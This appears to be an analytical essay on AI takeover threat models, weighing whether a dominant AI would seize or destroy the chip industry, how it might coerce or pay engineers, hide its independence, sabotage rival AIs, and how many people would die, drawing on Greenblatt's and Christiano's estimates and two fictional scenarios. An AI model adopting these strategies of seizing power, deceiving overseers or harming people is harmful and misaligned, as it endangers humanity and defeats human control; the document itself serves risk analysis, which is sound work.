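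### Could an AI survive if it killed everyone?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself. The argument is a reply to Yudkowsky's warning that losing to a very capable AI could look like everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. It has four steps:

1. AI systems need working chips and a constant supply of electricity.
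2. Chips last about five to seven years, and parts of the power grid often break.
3. People make the replacements, using skills that are mostly in their heads.
4. An AI that killed those people would therefore destroy the system that sustains it.

The chip lifetime is the weakest part of this argument. Suppose the AI has taken all 40 million H100-equivalents and needs only one million to keep going. If it loses 20% of its chips a year, the stock lasts about 16 years. If it loses 9%, about the rate Meta's failure records suggest, the stock lasts 39 years.

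Electricity would run out much sooner. One million H100-equivalents need about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. With nobody to deliver fuel or repair faults, most power grids would probably fail within days or weeks. An AI that shrank to 10,000 chips would need only 14 megawatts, which a solar farm with batteries could supply. It would still need robots to maintain the farm.

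AI Impacts accepts that the AI might work out how to do everything itself, but points out that it would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. Dexterous robots would not remove this risk, since most people are dexterous and still can't run a fab.

The AI could first practise making its own chips or running its own power grid. AI Impacts replies that people would easily notice this. That is a good answer if the AI is planning a surprise attack, but a dominant AI would already hold power and could practise openly.

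A dominant AI could also enslave or persuade the people it needed. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because there are so many of them, spread across many countries. But companies and governments already get these people to work together, mostly by paying them, and the AI could take over those arrangements.

An AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts agrees that such an AI could kill everyone and then fail, but thinks an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power.

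One reader objected that the argument was made without really trying to solve these problems from the AI's side, so it leaves out some obvious partial solutions. The most obvious are waiting for better robots and keeping the necessary workers, and both would leave many people alive for some time.

### Why would a captured fab be useless on its own?

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely shut down TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to the Bangkok Post's version, ASML told the Dutch government it could do this, and the government ran simulations of an invasion. The sources were anonymous, and both companies declined to comment.

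ASML might not even have to use the switch. The sources said EUV machines need so much upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. In a 2022 interview reported by Data Center Dynamics, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force" because its fabs depend on a constant connection to Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and software.

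Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, reach a similar conclusion about a single machine. Someone who obtained one could study its parts and some of the design choices, but would not gain the experience needed to make the parts work together, the relationships with suppliers or the ability to maintain the machine.

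A dominant AI would be in a better position than an invading army because it would hold power in the Netherlands as well as in Taiwan. It could keep the spare parts coming and control the remote switch for the EUV machines. It could deny people chips without destroying anything, by turning off any machine it didn't trust people with and turning it back on later. But it would still need the staff of the fabs, ASML and ASML's roughly 5,100 suppliers to keep working.

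dnhkng, in *The Silicon Leash*, a blog essay, goes further, arguing that a superintelligence would depend on human chipmakers for at least 10 to 20 years. Even with complete surveillance, the essay argues, an AI could not extract tacit knowledge from people who refused to cooperate. Its main example is that TSMC gets yields above 90% on its 3-nanometre process and Samsung only about 50%, although both buy the same machines.

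The comparison shows that buying the machines isn't enough, but it provides little evidence about whether coerced engineers would do good work. Tupolev's team designed a good bomber while imprisoned. An AI might also learn much of what the engineers know from the machines' records.

Those records may be very valuable. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, discusses an American bill that could stop ASML from servicing about 350 immersion DUV machines in China. The engineer warns that Chinese toolmakers could then take the machines apart and collect data that ASML uses to improve its designs and that even the fabs can't see. The engineer may overstate how much they could learn, but if the warning is even partly right, an AI that controlled ASML would start with much of this knowledge. It would also have a reason to wreck any machines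 it abandoned, so that people couldn't learn from them.

### How much of the work can robots do?

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, and South Korea has 1,066. Most of these machines repeat a few movements in one place, so people still have to repair them and deal with anything unexpected.

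Chipmakers are trying to automate the work that people still do in fabs. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, reports that Samsung's new robots will probably start with preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, writes that the three companies are also reportedly working on a common way to charge mobile robots, as groundwork for fabs without people. Unstaffed fabs are probably still years away, since the companies have yet to agree on how to charge the robots.

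Humanoid robots could in principle do jobs designed for people, but few do useful work yet. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites IDC's estimate that manufacturers shipped almost 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 70% went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data.

The others mostly do one simple job. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, humanoids loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in 11 months, or about 270 a day. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that a BMW manager said in August that the robots BMW was testing there were still slower than people. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot that separates pieces of fabric with a 97% success rate. The head of the robot's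 maker said humanoids still can't run a whole production process without people.

### When could an AI do without people?

In a January 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. Such a population would need robots, mines, power stations and chip factories as well as software.

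In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, disagree about how soon this could happen. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years, and thinks it might never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what is holding robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly the robots' intelligence, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are a problem too, because human hands are much more sensitive and human bodies can work for decades without factory repairs. He also points to a small delivery robot that seemed to work very well six years ago but still isn't common.

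Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. IDC expects shipments of humanoid robots to pass 750,000 a year by 2030, which would mean roughly doubling every year. If shipments kept doubling, manufacturers would have shipped more than 30 million robots in total by the end of 2035. That would fit Cotra's forecast only if each robot could do a worker's job and rarely broke down.

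A dominant AI might get there faster than either forecast, since it could order factories to build robots even if they were unprofitable. Some of the delays Lee describes come from costs and permits, which would matter much less to an AI that had seized power. But it would still need to give robots better hands and joints that last longer. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests that robots building other robots could create an independent infrastructure in about a year. That looks very optimistic, because humanoids are still learning to load metal parts.

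### Seizing or destroying in three situations

The better choice for the AI depends on how much of the work its robots can do. The durations in the table are based on Cotra's and Lee's forecasts, and a takeover could shorten or lengthen them.

| | Dependent on human chipmakers | Partly independent | Self-sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| What robots can do | Narrow jobs, as in 2026 | Most of the work in fabs, mines and power stations | Everything |
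| Better choice | Seize the industry and keep it running | Seize the plants it can run and destroy the rest | Take what is useful and destroy the rest |
| People it must keep alive and cooperative | Tens of millions, including chip and power engineers | Thousands to millions, many doing unskilled work | Nobody |
| For how long | Less than 10 years (Cotra) or about 40 (Lee) | A few years, or a decade or more (Lee) | Not at all |

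An AI that depended on human chipmakers would harm itself by destroying the industry. Its stock of chips would shrink every year, while people who escaped its control might start making new ones on old DUV machines within three to ten years. It could manage with the fabs closed for a year or two while it secured them, but not without the people who ran them. It would also need power station crews, miners, lorry drivers, and the farmers and doctors who kept everyone else alive.

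Even so, it would not need most people. A workforce of 30 million, for example, would be less than 0.4% of the world's population. The workers' families and suppliers would add many more people, and it would be hard to separate them from the rest of the economy. So an AI's dependence on people directly protects a limited workforce, and protects everyone else only as long as harming them would disrupt that workforce.

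A partly independent AI might have all the knowledge it needed but too few robot bodies. Cotra describes people with cameras and earpieces doing physical work under an AI's direction. She suggests thousands of people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks the AI would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. Fixing a machine at a mine in Chile, for example, would require someone in Chile.

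A dominant AI could keep one or two complete supply chains and destroy the other fabs, which would leave it with far fewer engineers to watch. But if it kept only one chain, a single earthquake or act of sabotage could stop production.

A self-sufficient AI could move any useful machines to places people couldn't reach, or build better ones. It might still seize a working fab to save time, but it would no longer need to keep the staff alive.

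### Coercion, trade and what happens afterwards

Threats alone would work poorly in a chip fab, because an engineer could contaminate a batch on purpose and blame an ordinary fault. The AI would see the yield fall but might not know whom to punish. It would probably do better to pay its engineers well, protect their families and treat their illnesses, while also threatening anyone it caught helping a rival.

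Skilled workers could also bargain together. TechNews, a Taiwanese news site, presents Samsung's plans for unstaffed fabs as a way to keep union strikes from disrupting production. Engineers under a dominant AI would have similar leverage as long as nobody could replace them. But people who only followed instructions through an earpiece would have very little leverage, since the AI could give the earpiece to someone else. The engineers could therefore lose their bargaining power years before the AI stopped needing human workers.

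If the AI asked chip workers to train robots or explain how they fixed a fault, they would probably know they were helping to replace themselves. It could promise to look after them afterwards, but nobody could make it keep the promise. Some would hold back what they knew or sabotage the robots, so the AI would have a reason to hide how close it was to managing without them.

The AI might not know whether it still needs human workers. Cotra expects a period when AIs and robots do most of the work and nobody knows whether the last few people are replaceable. A cautious AI could test this by running a fab, a mine and a power station without people for several years, while keeping the workers nearby in case something broke. If the test succeeded, the AI would have no practical reason to keep the workers alive.

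## How does the choice change predictions of force and deaths?

An AI that could run its own industry would have no practical need for people, but it might still leave them alive. Several people have guessed how many would die in a takeover. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) calls such probabilities gut feelings, and Greenblatt warns that his come from "low-effort notes". But Greenblatt and Christiano both say what they think would cause the deaths, so we can estimate how many of those deaths depend on whether targeted suppression would work.

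### Greenblatt's estimate

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt expects about 50% of the people now alive to die if AIs take over, and puts the chance of extinction at 25%. He counts some other fates as death, such as an AI rewiring people's brains so that they approve of it. He defines extinction as the takeover leading to everyone's death within 300 years.

The 50% is an average over many possible takeovers. Some might kill almost nobody and others everybody, so the figure does not mean that a typical takeover kills half of humanity.

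| Cause | Average share of people killed | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | About 30% | 15% |
| The takeover itself, including killing to stay in power | About 25%, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5%, on the same condition |
| A wish to kill people | No average given, but an 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 50% because the causes overlap, and nobody can die twice.

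Industrial expansion is the biggest cause of death. An AI that kept building factories and power plants would eventually make the Earth unlivable, even if it had nothing against people. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. With that delay, the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space, so it might spare people even if it had only a very slight reason to.

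Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI has such a reason at 85%. He also sees a 20% chance that a slight reason is not enough, for example because the AI is impatient or racing other AIs. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that people survive the expansion for this reason. After allowing for AIs that might care about people a lot or not want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that expansion kills a large share of people at about 25%.

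Other people objected to the 85%. One commenter on the blog version of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* could not go above 10% to 15%. In a separate online discussion of the notes, another pointed out that a short delay might put whole galaxies out of the AI's reach, so an AI that slightly liked having people around might still prefer an extra galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI gives up a tiny share of what it has, however much that is. People often behave this way, but nobody knows whether an AI would.

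Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of people to about 35%, and of the chance of something close to extinction to about 25%.

### Christiano's three causes

In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano said he thought a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He was estimating the chance that billions die. Greenblatt's 50% is instead an estimate of the average share of people killed.

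Christiano listed three main reasons why an AI might kill humanity:

1. Powerful AIs might fight each other. Growing a few days faster, or taking resources from people, could decide who wins.
2. Weak AIs might kill many people while taking over, either to carry out threats or because they had no other way to be sure that people were harmless.
3. An AI might want something that people's survival would get in the way of. It might want to turn the Earth into a giant data centre, for example, or simply dislike people.

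He thought war between AIs was the most likely of these. He thought an AI was less likely to kill people out of complete indifference, the case Soares's essay discusses.

### What would change if targeted suppression were enough?

If the dominant AI could stop rivals by controlling only chips and experts, it would have less reason to kill people to protect itself. That would remove part of Christiano's second cause. It would do little to prevent war between AIs, because those AIs would already exist and have their own chips. An AI that disliked people would also still have that reason to kill them.

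In Greenblatt's estimate, only the deaths from the takeover itself would fall much. Some of those would still occur, because that category includes killings by the AI to win power and deaths in other AIs' failed takeover attempts.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If the three causes are independent, the share of people who survive all of them is the product of the shares who survive each one. On Greenblatt's figures, 70% survive the expansion and 75% survive the takeover. If a wish to kill accounts for another 6% on average, which is a guess based on his 8% and 4%, then:

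0.70 × 0.75 × 0.94 ≈ 0.49

So about 51% of people die, very close to Greenblatt's own total. The table shows what happens when only the deaths from the takeover itself change. The halving and doubling are guesses, and the chance that the takeover itself causes extinction changes in proportion.

| Assumption | Killed by the takeover itself | Killed by all causes | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
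| Greenblatt's figures | 25% | 51% | 22% |
| Targeted suppression works and halves these deaths | 12.5% | 42% | 20% |
| The takeover itself kills nobody | 0% | 34% | 18% |
| Targeted suppression fails and these deaths double | 50% | 67% | 27% |

Halving the deaths from the takeover would save roughly 700 million people. But even if the takeover killed nobody, an average of about 2.8 billion people would still die from other causes, mostly industrial expansion.

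The choice matters less the deadlier the expansion is. If the expansion spared 10% of people on average, close to what the more pessimistic commenter's view implies, 93% would die in total, compared with 91% if the takeover were bloodless.

The causes may not be fully independent, though. An AI that feared a rival might not risk even a month's delay to build shelters for people. If targeted suppression removed that fear, it could also save some of the people whom the expansion would otherwise kill.

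In the discussion of Soares's essay, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people, and later reduced it to about 20%. That is a larger change than this choice would make to his estimates. Most of the uncertainty is about what the AI would want, and counting fabs or chips can't resolve it.

### Would a takeover kill half of humanity?

A later reply to Greenblatt argues that about 89% of people would die, on average, in a takeover. Its author expects AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone, and gives these chances for how things will turn out overall, whether or not there is a takeover:

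| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny number of people kept as if in a zoo | 29% |
| AI kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| AI kills fewer than 1% of people | 63% |

The 89% seems to count only the first two rows as takeovers. If half of humanity dies on average in the middle row, the calculation is (29 + 4) ÷ 37, which is 89%. This excludes takeovers that kill fewer than 1% of people. If 10 of the remaining 63 percentage points were such takeovers, the average would fall to 70%. If 20 were, it would be 58%, not far above Greenblatt's figure. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about whether an AI could take over with few deaths, which is more likely if targeted suppression works.

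The author's main argument for all-or-nothing outcomes is that people would fight back. If the AI's factories were making the Earth unlivable, people would resist desperately, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. It would be unlikely to kill billions and then let the survivors live.

A second argument is that societies can hold off a disaster until their defences fail, and then collapse quickly. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they have too many patients, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. The author also compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most of these accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only some of the passengers.

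The airliner comparison is weak because everyone on a plane is in the same crash, while eight billion people live in different places and depend on different supplies of food and power. Wars, famines and plagues have often killed a large part of a population without killing all of it. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people. Greenblatt guesses that even a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

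The point about resistance is better, but it applies mainly to an AI that is visibly destroying people's homes or food. If an AI took over only data centres and fabs, most people might not know how to fight it, or might not think it worth the risk. They would have more reason to fight if it later expanded.

The author's last argument would hold even if targeted suppression worked. The author claims that when today's AIs defy people, it is usually because they have slipped into a deluded or malicious persona. A future AI might do the same and kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests, without weighing whether it needed to kill anyone to prevent a rival.

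On this all-or-nothing view, the choice could matter more than on Greenblatt's. Suppose, as a guess, that targeted suppression moved 10 of the 29 percentage points from near-extinction to almost bloodless takeovers. The average share of people killed in a takeover would fall from 89% to 62%. The drop is large because each affected takeover would kill almost nobody instead of nearly everyone.

### How much force, and how many deaths?

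Breadth of control and number of deaths combine into four possible outcomes.

| | Few people die | Many people die |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow control** | The AI takes over fabs, data centres and major weapons. Most people's lives go on much as before. | The AI attacks only the AI and chip industries, but many people die nearby or when essential services fail. |
| **Broad control** | The AI watches or confines everyone and makes sure they have what they need to live. | The AI kills most people to make sure they can't resist or build a rival. |

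Narrow control with few deaths is most likely if a rival AI needs thousands of accelerators and the dominant AI can seize them without a war. The dominant AI would also have to leave the older fabs open or replace what they make. It would have more reason to be careful if it still needed chip engineers and the economy that supports them.

An AI that suppressed only the AI and chip industries could still kill many people if it was in a hurry or did not care who else it harmed. If it destroyed all of the roughly 2,700 fabs and large data centres, and 1,000 people died at each, 2.7 million people would die, or about one in 3,000 people worldwide. Far more might die in the following years if all chip production stopped.

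Control of the wider population becomes more likely if a few gaming cards are enough for a rival AI. To keep everyone alive as well, the dominant AI would need plenty of resources and a reason to do so.

Suppressing the whole population would take far more force than suppressing only the AI and chip industries. Suppose one guard, human or robot, can confine 50 people. Confining 100,000 experts and their families would take 12,000 guards, assuming six residents per worker, as in the Soviet closed cities. Confining all of humanity would take about 164 million. Manufacturers would need more than 200 years to ship that many humanoid robots at the rate IDC expects for 2030. Watching people in their own homes would take far fewer guards, but the AI would still need some way to stop anyone it caught.

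The AI is most likely to kill people on purpose if it has to treat the whole population as a threat but can't yet watch everyone. Its need for workers or a strong wish to keep people alive could still hold it back. An AI with no such wish might kill people even if it could watch them all, because killing them would take slightly fewer resources than watching them. It could also kill everyone for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as expansion or dislike.

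### Would a weaker AI kill more people?

Greenblatt thinks a less powerful AI would probably kill a larger share of people while taking over, because it would have a harder time making victory almost certain without killing them. Christiano has a similar worry about weak AIs. Another commenter goes further and finds it plausible that humanity would survive a takeover only if a single AI got so far ahead, so quickly, that it barely had to worry about people.

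Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a weak AI has a 10% chance of losing power if it spares people. Killing most of them would cut this to 4%, but the attempt would add a 3% chance of disaster for the AI. Its total risk would still fall from 10% to about 7%. A much stronger AI might have only one chance in 100,000 of losing power. It would have almost nothing to gain from killing people, and even a slight wish to keep them alive could outweigh that gain.

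The difference in force supports the same conclusion. A weak AI would have too few robots and computers to watch or confine everyone, so if it couldn't stop rivals by targeting the chip industry, it would have fewer ways to control people without killing them.

But a weak AI would also depend more on human workers, and it might be unable to kill everyone. A massacre could provoke a response it could not survive. The AI would therefore have more reason to kill many people but less reason to kill everyone. That makes killing only part of the population more plausible than the all-or-nothing argument implies.

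The number of AIs may matter too. If fairly weak AIs could attempt a takeover, more of them might try, and Greenblatt argues that with many rogue AIs, at least one is more likely to benefit from mass deaths. If 20 AIs each had a 2% chance of benefiting, the chance that at least one would benefit is about one in three. The commenter who worried about weak AIs doubted that the number made much difference, because they thought almost any hostile AI would benefit from killing people unless it was powerful enough to ignore them.

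Greenblatt's claim is convincing for deaths from the takeover, but it may not hold for total deaths. A stronger AI could expand its industry faster and further, and expansion is the largest cause of death in his estimate. A strong AI might take over peacefully and kill everyone later, which would be more deaths than the hundreds of millions a weak AI might cause to gain power.

There are no real cases to check these predictions against. According to Axios, Bengio and colleagues concluded in their 2026 report that today's AI systems can't cause humanity to lose control.

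### Two fictional takeovers

Two well-known scenarios describe a takeover in enough detail to show what the AI does about chips and rivals. In the first, AI 2027, companies and governments keep racing to build better AI. By the end of 2027 people have probably lost their last realistic chance of staying in control, though few realise it. The leading American and Chinese AIs then secretly agree on a joint successor that serves them both. In 2029 people mistake this agreement for a peace deal and install the successor on both countries' computers.

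The AI has now dealt with its main rival without destroying any fabs. The scenario's notes suggest that once most of a country's computers were running such a successor, it would also track down any hidden data centres that broke the agreement. This is the most successful form of targeted suppression, because people willingly hand over the hardware.

Most people then live in great comfort for a while. By 2030 the AI's factories have filled the areas that people set aside for them, and the AI gets permission to expand into the rest. In mid-2030 it kills everyone because they are in the way, not because they might build a rival, so a more concentrated chip industry would not have saved them.

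The other scenario comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself from the company that built it. About five months after its release, competing AIs have become its main concern. It ruins other companies' training runs, turns researchers against their employers and introduces subtle flaws into new chips.

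However, Sable can't reach some military labs, because their computers aren't connected to outside networks. It therefore looks for ways to weaken humanity as a whole while keeping the infrastructure it needs. It causes a worldwide disaster that kills 10% of people within six months, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers. People then turn to AI for help, and every GPU in the world ends up running a smaller version of Sable.

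Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that Sable has a practical reason not to kill everyone at this stage, since it could not survive once the power failed and nobody was maintaining the data centres. Three years after it first appears, Sable finds a way to make itself superintelligent. After that it no longer needs people, and they all die, either killed deliberately or as a side effect of its expansion.

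| | AI 2027 | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does to the chip industry | Takes over the computers and keeps industry growing | Sabotages new chips, then gets the use of every GPU |
| How it deals with rival AIs | Makes a deal with the main one | Sabotages those it can reach |
| When large numbers of people first die | Mid-2030, about two and a half years after people lose control | Within about a year of the AI's release |
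| When everyone is dead | Mid-2030 | After the AI becomes superintelligent, in its third year or later |
| Why people die | They are in the way of expansion | At first, to weaken human control; later, probably through deliberate killing or expansion |

In Sable's story, targeted suppression fails because a few labs are out of reach, so the AI harms people everywhere. But Sable has not yet taken over when this happens. An AI that already controlled governments and armies could probably close those labs by force without harming the rest of the population.

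If Sable had been able to reach the labs, about 800 million people might not have died in the first six months. They would probably still have died later, because the superintelligent AI neither needs them nor cares about them. In both stories, the AI's choice of how to suppress rivals affects when people die more than how many eventually die.

Neither story is strong evidence, since the writers decided what the AI would do. Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending of the Sable story as a real prediction. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer, who worked with the AI 2027 team and so is not neutral, also finds the story needlessly dramatic because it relies on an invented technique that makes one AI suddenly dangerous. The objection matters here because Sable has to act in secret while people can still shut it down and other AIs may overtake it. If people gradually hand over the economy, as they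 do in AI 2027, an AI can wait until it is safe and does not need to kill anyone to get there.
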